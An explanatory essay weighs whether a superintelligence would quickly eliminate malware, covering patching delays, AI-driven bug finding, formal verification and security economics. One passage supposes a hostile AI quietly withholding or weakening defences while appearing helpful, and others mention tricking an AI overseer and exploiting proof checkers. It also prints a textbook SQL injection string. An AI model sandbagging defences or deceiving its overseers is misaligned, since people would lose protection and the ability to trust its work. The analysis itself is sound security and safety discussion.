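# Would a Superintelligence Quickly Solve Computer Viruses?

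## What a computer virus is and what solving the problem would mean

A computer virus is a program that copies itself by inserting its code into other programs. In everyday speech the word covers all hostile software, and this is usually what people mean when they ask whether a superintelligence, an intellect far above the human level, would soon eliminate viruses. Programmers wrote the first self-copying programs as experiments and for amusement. Criminals and governments later found uses for them, and an industry has spent decades fighting them without getting rid of them. The question is whether that failure came from a lack of intelligence, which a superintelligence would supply, or from something that more intelligence would not change.

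People who expect a quick end to the problem tend to argue that much hostile software gets in through mistakes in code, and that finding and correcting mistakes is intellectual work, which a far better intellect should do far better. Those who expect the problem to last tend to point to human behaviour, since attackers change their methods whenever a defence works and owners leave known repairs uninstalled for months. Some of the disagreement also comes from the words "solved" and "quickly", which can each mean several things, so someone can say yes on one reading and no on another without contradiction.

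The answer matters for AI risk because some forecasts assume that advanced AI will secure the world's computers. Vitalik Buterin (2025) expects this to happen eventually in *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a well-known scenario of AI takeover. He notes that other forecasts assume a hostile AI could break into every country's defences at once, which would leave people with few ways to resist it.

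### Viruses, worms and malware

A computer virus is a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. This definition comes from Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987). Computer scientists still use it, and one of them, Marion, calls it foundational.

A virus can spread without special permissions because it runs with the permissions of whoever starts the infected program. If Ben runs Anna's infected spreadsheet program, the virus can write itself into Ben's files because Ben is allowed to change them. Cohen's example has a routine that copies the virus, a test for when to do damage and a routine that does the damage, but only the copying makes it a virus. He also sketched a harmless virus that asks the user's permission, compresses a program file to save disk space and unpacks it whenever someone runs it.

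A worm also copies itself, but it needs no host program and spreads from machine to machine over a network.

Both of those definitions concern how a program spreads, but malware is defined by its purpose. It is any program written to act against the interests of the computer's owner. NIST, the American standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions in its glossary, and most describe software meant to do something unauthorised that exposes what should stay secret, alters what should stay intact or stops what should keep running. Viruses and worms are kinds of malware, as are spyware and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones), though Cohen's compression virus is not. People who ask about "viruses" would hardly be satisfied if self-copying programs disappeared but spyware remained widespread, so the question is really about malware.

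### One flaw, from discovery to a safe machine

A flaw, which security writers usually call a vulnerability, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use. An invented example is a flaw in free software that opens picture files. One unpaid volunteer, the maintainer, looks after this software. Photo album apps, web browsers and a make of hospital scanner all contain a copy of it.

A picture file begins by stating the picture's size. Suppose the software that opens it reserves that much memory and copies the picture in without checking that it fits. If the picture is larger than stated, the excess data overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can design that data so that the computer runs instructions hidden in the file. Such a picture is an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a flaw to make a machine do what the attacker wants. The attacker separately chooses what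 the hidden instructions do. They might install spyware, or they might mail the picture to everyone in the victim's address book and do the same on each machine that opens it, which would make it a worm.

A flaw is a zero-day until the software's maintainer releases a repair, though definitions vary slightly. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack* describes an attack that exploits a "previously unknown" flaw. The definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, taken from a US commission on cyber defence, also includes flaws that someone knows about but has not disclosed. The broader definition fits the problem better, because an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, and what matters to a machine's owner is that no repair exists.

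Securing a machine against a flaw takes five steps, which make up the repair chain. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it, write the patch, release it and install it.

Suppose a researcher finds the picture flaw on 1 March by feeding the software thousands of damaged pictures until one crashes it. She writes to the maintainer. He has other reports waiting, and some are mistaken, so he spends until 8 March getting to hers, repeating the crash on his own machine and working out whether an attacker could exploit it. He then writes a patch, which is a change to the software that repairs the flaw. This one is a short check that compares the picture's size with the reserved memory. He spends longer testing that genuine pictures still open than he did writing the check. On 20 March he releases the new version with a notice that describes the flaw.

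The flaw is now what TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls an n-day, rather than a zero-day. But the hospital is no safer than it was on 19 March, and may be less safe, because attackers can learn from the notice where to look. The scanner's manufacturer has to build the new version into its own product and test it. Then a technician at the hospital has to take the scanner out of use and install the update. If she does this in October, the scanner will have been open for more than six months to an attack that anyone could read about.

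CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the same path. CERT/CC is a centre that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must repair them. It counts six phases because it treats the report to the maker as a separate phase. Researchers find and report flaws, makers and coordinators confirm them, and makers prepare the patches. CERT/CC lists only the "deployer", meaning whoever runs the machine, for installation, so the others cannot complete that step.

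The phases also don't always follow the order in the story. CERT/CC's *Phases of CVD* explains that they can recur because each company that receives a report may need to check it independently. The scanner's manufacturer might therefore repeat much of what the maintainer did in the first week of March. An attacker only needs to find the flaw and have a working exploit.

### Three meanings of "solved"

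Solving the virus problem could mean that defenders would recognise every malicious program, that attackers would have no flaws left to exploit, or that malware would still exist but do little harm. Meeting one of these standards would not guarantee meeting the others.

Recognizing viruses requires a test that correctly classifies any program before it runs. Cohen proved a limit on such tests, but even without that limit, someone would have to decide what counts as malicious. For example, a compiler is a program that translates what programmers write into a form the computer can run. *Cure of Computer Viruses* points out that a compiler used to produce a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, even though nobody wants compilers deleted.

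Even if a perfect test for malicious programs existed and ran as an online service, it would not protect the hospital scanner, whose software is too old to contact the service. Ransomware, which locks an owner's files until the owner pays, could still disable the scanner and force the hospital to send patients home.

A virus could still spread on a system with no usable flaws. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reports that he hid a virus in a new utility on a shared computer and announced the utility on the system's bulletin board, without exploiting any programming mistakes. In each of five trials, he gained full control of the system in under an hour, because people ran the program and the virus used the permissions they already had. An office worker who installs a fake invoice viewer today gives an attacker their permissions in the same way, even if the underlying software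 is sound.

"No usable flaw" also has a weaker version, and Buterin holds something close to it. He claims that the software on which lives depend could be free of the flaws that let an attacker take it over. He still expects some mistakes in software to remain, partly because it is often hard to state what people want from a program, and partly because companies will spend their gains on writing more code where security matters little. Whether securing that critical software counts as solving the problem depends on how much of the world's software a person cares about.

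Most users would say that the virus problem had gone away if infections were common but took up only a few minutes of their time. This could happen even if code were as faulty as ever and half of all malware went undetected. Every machine would keep each program in a sealed compartment, so that a malicious picture could damage only the picture viewer, and would restore itself from a clean copy overnight.

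Whether viruses do "little harm" depends on whether we measure average yearly losses or the worst attack that could happen. Ordinary malware might shrink to a minor nuisance while one hostile government keeps a single exploit that can shut down a power grid. That world has solved the problem by the first measure but not by the second. Buterin is concerned with the worst attack when he asks whether an attacker could gain control of "the thing keeping us alive", and so are most people who come to the subject from AI risk. A company that insures small businesses would probably look at yearly losses.

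### Advising, acting and "quickly"

Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, and he counted social skills and wisdom as well as creative scientific work. His later definition, which Wikipedia quotes, requires performance far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they manage tasks that no single person could, they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a conversation.

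By the same reasoning, today's security industry is not a superintelligence, and neither is a program that finds flaws better than any human but can do nothing else. The breadth of Bostrom's definition matters to the virus question because a superintelligence in his sense would be better than anyone at both spotting the picture flaw and persuading the hospital to update early.

His definition concerns the system's abilities, not what people would allow it to do. As Wikipedia notes, people use "superintelligence" both for systems that solve problems put to them, such as an engineering assistant, and for agents that act in the world. A system that only gives advice might find the picture flaw, confirm it and write the patch in minutes. Like the researcher, it would then have to wait for the maintainer to release the new version and for the technician to install it. A system with the power to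 change machines could itself install the patch on the scanner.

The owner or a law might grant that power, or the system might break in and repair what it finds. Software that spreads in order to clean up has a precedent. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper copied itself around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson responded with Reaper, a program that deleted Creeper and was by some accounts a virus too.

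"Quickly" has no agreed length either. If it means days, the answer depends heavily on whether the system may act or only advise, since a manufacturer's tests and a hospital's timetable normally take longer. If it means years, an adviser has time to persuade people, and the old scanner may be replaced by one with better software. Buterin's optimism is mostly about the longer run. He grants that in the short term an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs, but he expects defenders to gain the advantage once developers can run such tools on every version before release. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the takeover scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He doubts that defenders would get that far soon enough, though he agrees that slower AI progress would leave more time to develop and deploy defences.

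A longer deadline, such as ten years, complicates the problem because programmers and AI systems will keep writing software in the meantime. A promised solution would have to cover that new code too.

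## The case that greater intelligence would end the problem

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered germs and microscopic robots. He considered copying inside computer networks mild by comparison, a nuisance that at worst disables a machine or takes down a network.

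The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil answered him that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000), using the computer virus as his test case. People had once feared that viruses would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil argued that an "immune system" had instead developed in response and had been largely effective. He put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

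That is a claim about containment. It fits the weakest meaning of "solved", in which malware still exists but does little harm, so viruses could circulate for ever without refuting it. Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged that the immune system worked very well but not perfectly, that viruses did billions of dollars of damage, and that they remained a concern. He put the benefit at hundreds of times the damage, down from well over a thousand times in 2000, and cited no source for either figure. His other evidence was that nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds, a measure that would miss local harm such as a hospital losing its scanner to ransomware.

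Kurzweil also had a reason to think defenders could do better. People respond half-heartedly to viruses because viruses destroy files but rarely kill anyone. In a discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he predicted that the response to a lethal self-copying threat would be hundreds of times more intense. If he is right, people have chosen to put up with some of the damage that viruses do today.

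However, Kurzweil (2006) also argued that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it meets, and that there is not much you can do against a system that is smarter than you and "bent on your destruction". Ordinary malware has never tested this, because a virus is a fixed program and the engineers who study it are far more intelligent than it is, even if its author is their equal. Kurzweil's immune system depends on that advantage, and malware that could outthink the engineers would reverse it. His argument therefore holds only if the defenders have the greater intelligence. The only way he could suggest to ensure this was to build AI within a society that has good values, and he admitted that this was not foolproof.

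### Flaws as mistakes that run out

Other optimists expect flaws to disappear, and the strongest version of their argument has three premises.

1. A flaw is a mistake in reasoning. The author of the picture software assumed that no picture would be larger than its stated size, and a more careful thinker would have noticed that one could be.
2. A program is a finite text, so it contains a finite number of these mistakes.
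3. A sufficiently good reasoner can find and repair mistakes faster than programmers make new ones.

If all three hold, the stock of flaws shrinks, and enough intelligence brings it to nothing or nearly nothing.

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, has defended this conclusion for years. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2024) imagined a time when AI finds flaws in software before its makers ship it. Old code would then be vulnerable, new code would be secure, and software flaws would eventually be "a thing of the past". He called this a reasonable extrapolation but said the world was not even remotely there yet. The argument also depends on repairs lasting. Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that a defender who finds and patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until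 somebody patches it.

The first premise covers only mistakes in code, not cases where a worker installs malware disguised as an invoice viewer. The second premise is true of any program that never changes, but it establishes little by itself because programs are regularly changed.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Better reviewing keeps the number of flaws falling only if it improves faster than the volume of code grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 100 a year, and by the end of each year reviewers have removed half of all the flaws present. The total falls to 550 after one year and 325 after two, but it levels off at about 100, because by then the reviewers are removing only as many as the programmers add. If the reviewers remove 99 per cent instead, the total settles at about one. If AI also helps the programmers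 write ten times as much code of the same quality, it settles at about ten.

This is why Schneier and Buterin put so much hope in searching for flaws before release. If a developer's tools catch a flaw on the day someone writes it, it never reaches users, and nobody has to install a patch.

Schneier does not think the transition to that world will be safe. Attackers can turn the same tools on software that is already in use, and many internet-connected devices have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them. In an earlier essay, *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, he wrote that he would bet on a future without software flaws, but he expected people in that future to worry about whatever more advanced attack techniques AI systems had come up with.

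### Closing the gap between machines and experts

Less than eighteen months after Schneier wrote that the world was not remotely there, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, announced that it could see the end of the problem. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox that repaired 271 flaws it had found using Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which TechSpot credits to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, explains why he thinks defenders can now win "decisively".

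Holley starts by admitting that browser makers never expected to eliminate exploits. They tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and so valuable that even those attackers would hesitate to waste one. For example, Firefox runs each website in a sealed compartment, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to get out of the compartment. Mozilla has also written parts of the browser in Rust, a programming language that prevents some very common kinds of mistake, but it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

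Defenders had two ways to look for the flaws that remained. One was fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, as the researcher in the hospital example did with her damaged pictures. Fuzzing is cheap, but it reaches some parts of a program much better than others. The other was to have an expert read the code and reason about it, which finds flaws that fuzzing misses, but experts are scarce and slow. Holley argues that attackers benefited from this gap between what fuzzing and experts can find, because an attacker can put months of expert work into finding a single flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.

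If a browser has 1,000 parts and an expert needs a month to search each one, the defender needs 1,000 months of expert work to search them all, while an attacker can pick one promising part and spend a month on it. If a machine could search each part as well as the expert for the price of an hour's work, the attacker's search would become cheaper too, and the defender would still have to search 1,000 times as much. But the defender could now afford to search the whole browser. Once the defender had searched every part and repaired the flaws it found, the attacker would have none left to find, however much it spent.

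Holley's argument therefore depends most on the search being complete, which he supports with two observations. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model cannot, so the model seems able to find the flaws that an attacker's experts would find. The model had also found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found, and Holley takes this as a sign that there are no stranger flaws left for later models to find.

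The second observation is weaker than the first. A model can report only the flaws it is able to find, so Mozilla would have seen the same thing whether or not harder ones remained. Later evidence is mixed. A follow-up post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), describes flaws that were 15 and 20 years old, and another in code that researchers inside and outside the company had already fuzzed extensively. These support the idea that a better reasoner finds flaws that others have missed. But in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), a newer model from a rival company found 81 more. Some of those may be in newer code. Still, the first search, which Mozilla called an initial evaluation, does not seem to have found every flaw in the browser.

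Holley adds a condition in a footnote. He believes the defects are finite in a useful sense because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about whether each part was correct. If AI systems write more and more of the code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. He calls comprehensibility "an essential property to maintain", especially in browsers and operating systems. His argument is therefore hard to extend to a superintelligence, which might write code far plainer than any human's but might also write code that no human could follow, leaving people to trust its claim that the flaws were gone.

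Schneier agreed with Holley within days, but with a condition. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and can get the patches to users quickly. That condition is hard to meet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that a freely available model used Mozilla's published fixes to work out how to attack Firefox before users had received the fixes.

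### Proof instead of search

Even a long search for flaws can miss some. Formal verification aims to show that none remain. It is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets a written specification. For the picture software, the specification might require that the program never writes outside the memory it has reserved. The researcher's fuzzing tried thousands of pictures, whereas a proof would cover every possible picture, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

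The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that AI should write software together with a proof that the software meets its specification, and that computers should refuse to run anything without one. They want to build much of the world's critical infrastructure on such proofs, and they list security against break-ins among the early uses.

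Verification has been rare because people found the proofs laborious to write. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to change this because finding a proof is a search problem and checking one is easy. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but a program of about 300 lines can check a finished proof in time proportional to its length.

Good reasoners can also shorten the search by breaking a proof into parts. If a proof of length 2*n* takes about 2^(2*n*) attempts to find, then two separate proofs of length *n* take about 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For *n* = 20 that is roughly two million attempts instead of a trillion. The saving depends on spotting the right intermediate step, which takes intelligence.

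Because proofs are easy to check, nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) applies this point to today's chatbots, which often state falsehoods with confidence. He argues that it does not matter if they produce nonsense, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

This may answer Kurzweil's worry about a smarter opponent. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* similarly says that a system designed and run by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. If that is right, extra intelligence would stop helping the attacker past a certain point, unlike in chess, where the stronger player can expect to win.

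Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only safe basis. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could check them all and either confirm that a safety property always holds or find a case where it fails. If no proof exists, then a way to violate the property must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This argument is about whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found one. Software can be perfectly secure without anyone being able to show it, but its owners would be relying on luck or weaker evidence.

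In a comment under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, Thane Ruthenis argues that "mathematically verifiable" tools from a hostile superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checker or lead people to misunderstand what the tools did. Tegmark and Omohundro address the first danger by letting AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, which is short enough for people to examine closely.

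The second danger is harder to remove because it concerns the specification, which must be right for the whole argument from proof to work. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to humans, with AI to help. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That may be so, but the users in Cohen's experiments had valid credentials, and so does the office worker who opens the fake invoice viewer. A computer could satisfy that specification and still run the malware. A better specification would have to describe what the worker meant to allow, and Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the difficult part as AI takes over the proofs.

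A proof about software also holds in practice only if the hardware behaves as the mathematics describes. Tegmark and Omohundro list this among the unsolved problems, and Buterin thinks hardware standards will have to rise a great deal.

### Cheap labour

Security experts already know remedies for some of the cases that proof leaves open, such as the invoice viewer. The viewer needs to read only one invoice, but on most computers it can read everything its user can. An administrator could write rules that confine each program to the files it needs, but the work is tedious, so it often goes undone. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* gives the example of SELinux, a set of tools for writing such rules on the Linux operating system. SELinux allows very fine control, but it is extremely annoying to configure. Someone may have to write a hundred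 lines of permissions for one small program, run it, see what breaks and work out which permission is missing.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI could do this work quickly and cheaply. The same applies to investigating suspicious events on a network, most of which nobody has time to look into properly, and to checking each command an employee types before the computer runs it. These defences all exist already, but the cost of staff time limits how much people use them.

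Of the optimistic arguments, this one requires the least capable AI. A tireless and competent administrator would be enough, which is much less than a superintelligence, and the argument does not depend on flaws running out. The benefit it predicts is also smaller. Redwood Research wrote mainly about the staff of AI companies stealing data, and is "very unsure" whether the measures would radically reduce the risk overall.

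The argument depends most on whether the AI can be trusted. An AI that reads every command and sets every permission has more power over the network than any employee, so an attacker who tricked it would gain a great deal. Redwood Research sets aside the possibility that the AI wants to cause harm, and treats attackers tricking the AI as a serious problem that still needs research.

### Whether a superintelligence could fail

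Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, combines several of these arguments. He expects developers to use AI both to search for flaws and to prove code correct. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that he has since called AI-assisted verification one of the most important tools computer security will have. He also forecasts a lasting advantage for defenders, which he acknowledges is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in the field.

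Part of his evidence is that the number of bugs per thousand lines of code has been falling where programmers use the best available techniques. He took this trend from a survey that an AI research tool compiled, so it is weak support for such a large forecast. He also cites the spread of sealed compartments in consumer software.

Buterin's more interesting argument is about consistency. In the takeover scenario he was answering, a hundred million superintelligent copies each think at 2,400 times human speed. If all of them could not write code free of the flaws that let an attacker seize a critical system, he argues, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario depicts. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could cure ageing within a few years but that software will always be full of security flaws. However, it shows at most that such a system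 could write secure code, not that it would do so for the people who need protection.

Buterin's conclusion depends on that further step. He assumes that capable tools for finding flaws and verifying code are openly available, so that no single party gets far ahead. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, objects that in the scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AI systems would belong to one hostile coalition. Those systems could fail to produce the defenses that would stop them, or produce poor ones.

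Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that an AI which held back in this way would risk discovery. Its developers could ask human experts to list promising defences and grow suspicious if the AI had missed the best ones. Kokotajlo doubts this would work in practice. He expects that the AI and the company running it could fund plenty of worthwhile defensive projects but leave out the few that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether the omission was evidence of bad intent.

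## The case that the problem would stay hard

Even if a superintelligence found every flaw in the world's software and wrote a correct patch for each within hours, people might not install the patches. Correct patches already exist for a great many flaws, and people leave some of them uninstalled for years.

No single author has set out this whole view, but its parts support one another. A known fix still has to be applied, and the people who could apply it often lose little if they don't, because the damage falls on somebody else. Those who do want to act can't change old software freely, since other people's work depends on it behaving as it always has. Attackers also respond to every defence by looking for a way round it. These points hold even if attackers are no cleverer than defenders and the number of flaws is finite.

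### A mistake with a known fix

SQL injection shows how long a flaw can outlive its remedy. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a hospital's website asks patients for their surname and looks up their appointments. The program pastes whatever the patient typed into a command:

`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = 'Jones'`

The quotation marks show where the surname begins and ends. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a name has supplied quotation marks of his own, and the command becomes:

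`SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The database now looks for records in which the surname is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets every patient's appointments. With different text, he might be able to alter or delete them.

The standard fix is for the programmer to write `WHERE surname = ?` and send the typed text separately from the command. The database interprets the command before it handles the text, so it treats a stray quotation mark as part of the surname. This takes about as much typing as the unsafe version.

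The fix for SQL injection is older than the best-known public warning about it. Java's standard database tools offered queries of this kind in 1997. Jeff Forristal described the attack under a pseudonym in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998, and wrote that Microsoft did not consider it a problem. More than 25 years later, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues the kinds of mistake behind security flaws, based the list on 39,080 recorded flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). First place went to cross-site scripting, which is much the same mistake, in that a web page treats one visitor's text as instructions and runs them in other visitors' browsers.

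The ranking makes SQL injection look somewhat worse than it is. A weakness can rise a place because another one fell, and the score doesn't account for how many people use the faulty program. The list includes only four SQL injection flaws that attackers are known to have used. When MITRE (2025) ranked weaknesses by known attacks instead, SQL injection dropped out of the top ten, while the kind of memory overflow in the picture software came ninth. @IT's *もう「CVSSで重大→修正急務」は限界* (2026) reports figures for open-source software in 2025 from the code-hosting company GitHub, which also put cross-site scripting first but leave SQL injection outside the top three.

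Even so, one such flaw can do enormous damage. In 2023 a criminal group called Clop used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program companies use to send each other files, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. The flaw was a zero-day, so those customers had no patch to install, but MOVEit's maker could have avoided it with a long-established technique.

An optimist can reasonably reply that the mistake survives because every new programmer has to learn about it and then remember it on every line, whereas a machine that writes or reviews all the code needs to learn it only once. Today's models have certainly learned it, but tests by Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells training and tools for secure programming, suggest that they don't reliably act on it. The company used more than 30 AI models to build over 15,000 applications and published the results in November 2026.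 The models produced between 0.24 and 3.66 flaws per thousand lines of code. The company compares this with a Stanford estimate of about 0.08 for code that people wrote without AI, though the two studies measured flaws differently.

Pieter Danhieux, the company's co-founder, says the models can write secure code but "don't do it by default". Giving them a curated set of security rules reduced the measured risk by up to 70 per cent. The company sells such rules, so that figure needs independent confirmation. More surprisingly, more capable models did not reliably write more secure code. Without any rules, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-6 Luna had a mean risk score of 19.4, while Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.6.

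This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a system that could find every SQL injection flaw could presumably avoid writing them too. But somebody would still have to want secure code enough to ask for it and to accept whatever delay or inconvenience it caused.

### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), a classic paper by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does.

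One of his examples was the cash machine. If an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

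Owners of home computers are in the same position as the careless banks. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's example of a person who might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine from viruses, but would not pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine against Amazon or Microsoft. The owner of an infected computer may barely notice that it is sending out thousands of copies of a worm, and the harm falls on the strangers who receive them.

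Anderson also explained why software makers release products before making them secure. People want the operating system that runs the most programs, and programmers write for the system that the most people have, so an early lead tends to grow. A company that spends an extra six months on security may lose the market to a rival, so it is rational to release a product now and get it right by the third version. Strict security would also annoy the outside programmers whom the company needs to win over early on, so makers leave it out at first and add some once customers find it hard to switch.

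Buyers can't easily punish companies for selling insecure software, because they can't tell a secure program from an insecure one. They won't pay extra for security they can't see, so a company that spends money on it has higher costs but can't charge more. Anderson compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car offer only the price of a bad one.

Superintelligence would weaken some of these incentives by making security cheaper. Suppose a flaw will cost a software company £10,000 in lost business and its customers £1 million in damage, while a repair costs £50,000. The repair is worth making overall, but the company would lose £40,000 by making it. If AI cut the cost of the repair to £5,000, the company would gain by making it, even without new laws or moral pressure.

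The argument that AI will make security cheap is weaker when companies neglect security to avoid delaying a launch. An AI may do six months of security work in a day, but a rival with a similar AI can use that day to add features, so both companies still have the same reason to put security second. SQL injection also weakens the argument, because it persists even though preventing it in new code has cost almost nothing since the 1990s.

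Anderson's remedy was to put the loss on whoever is best placed to prevent it. Governments have moved slowly in that direction. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that in September 2026 the American cyber defence agency, CISA, was still arguing that software makers should remove recurring weaknesses at the source, which would take the burden off the people who defend the finished products. A superintelligence could quickly draft an excellent liability law, but legislators would have to pass it over the objections of the companies that now avoid paying for the losses.

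### Unforeseen friction

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made a more general argument for expecting delays. He started with the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Most military professionals agreed. Then fighter planes improved, engineers developed radar, and cities withstood bombing far better than expected. Armstrong thought that nobody could have predicted radar, but that people should have predicted that something would make bombers less effective.

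He gave two reasons. The first is that forecasters underestimate opposition, because many clever people go to work against any weapon as soon as it looks unstoppable. The second is that forecasters leave out details they don't know about, and an unknown detail is more likely to spoil a plan than to help it. In an invented example, a plan that needs five independent things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance of doing so on time, has only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding on time (0.9⁵).

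Armstrong aimed this at forecasts in which an AI improves itself and takes over the world within hours or days, and he thought the point about opposition mattered less there. It matters a great deal for viruses, because malware writers are the sort of opponents he had in mind and have a long record of adapting. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on the post, gave an example from copy protection. An analyst had predicted that attackers would need ten years to break BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray films. The first discs that used it went on sale in October 2007, and people were getting round versions of it by November. Copy protection is unusually hard to defend because the attacker owns the player and can study it at leisure, but a malware writer can also buy an antivirus program and test his work against it at home.

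The end of the bomber story supports the optimists. Armstrong pointed out that Baldwin was eventually right, once nuclear missiles had replaced bombers. Friction only delayed the outcome. If malware followed the same pattern, a superintelligence would eliminate it, but later and by other means than people now imagine.

Several commenters disputed the argument. One suspected hindsight, because by Armstrong's reasoning people should also have expected a defence against nuclear missiles, and no reliable one had appeared. Another said that Armstrong had mixed up predictions about technology with predictions about policy. This commenter claimed that people could have built cities on the Moon by 2000 but chose not to. The virus question can be divided in the same way, into whether a superintelligence could secure the world's computers and whether people would let it and pay for it. The answers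 may differ, and sceptics mostly have the second question in mind.

The best reply was that intelligence produces good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose an observer who had watched a billion years of evolution saw the first large-brained apes and thought that brains might be a thousand times more efficient than evolution, but that something would surely go wrong. The observer would be right to be less certain but wrong to lower the estimate, because humans used their intelligence to find and exploit the most favourable opportunities. Armstrong answered that good surprises hardly matter in his scenario, since a takeover in five minutes is no worse for its victims than one in an hour. He accepted that a lucky discovery might let a less capable AI begin a takeover, but still held that most surprises would be bad.

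His first answer doesn't carry over to viruses, because the question there is partly about speed and a good surprise could change the result. For instance, instead of persuading ten thousand hospitals to update their scanners, a superintelligence might find a way for ordinary network equipment to remove dangerous pictures before they arrive. Nobody knows how many such shortcuts exist. The friction argument is a good reason to distrust any exact timetable, but a much weaker reason to think that a solution must come late.

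### Tools that go unused

The same discussion also asked why few people use some existing defences. Wei Dai said he had concluded more than ten years earlier that the economics of computer security greatly favoured attackers, so he had moved away from the field. A commenter called Pentashagon asked when Dai expected that to change, since "all of the technological pieces are in place". The pieces were compilers that produce proofs about the programs they translate, and programs that carry such proofs for the computer to check. But Pentashagon knew of no operating system that used them.

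Wei Dai, who said he was no expert in this area, suspected that the tools weren't ready, because otherwise someone would have deployed them on a large scale. Perhaps they ran too slowly, or people found it too hard to define "secure" precisely.

A commenter called asr, who worked in computer systems research, disagreed. Engineers could build such a system "tomorrow", asr wrote, without any major research breakthrough. It need not run slowly, because the computer would check the proof when loading a program, not while running it. Java already did something similar on a smaller scale. The barrier was that somebody would first have to rebuild the operating system and the shared libraries, which would be hugely expensive and would mean giving up a lot of old software.

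Research from the following year gives Wei Dai some support. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) reviews ways to attack such systems and describes how an attacker can make a program do unintended work when its proof doesn't cover enough of what the machine can do. So some of the tools needed more work, but this doesn't show that such weaknesses kept companies from using them. On Anderson's account of the market, in which buyers can't see security and won't pay for it, companies would have left even perfect tools unused.

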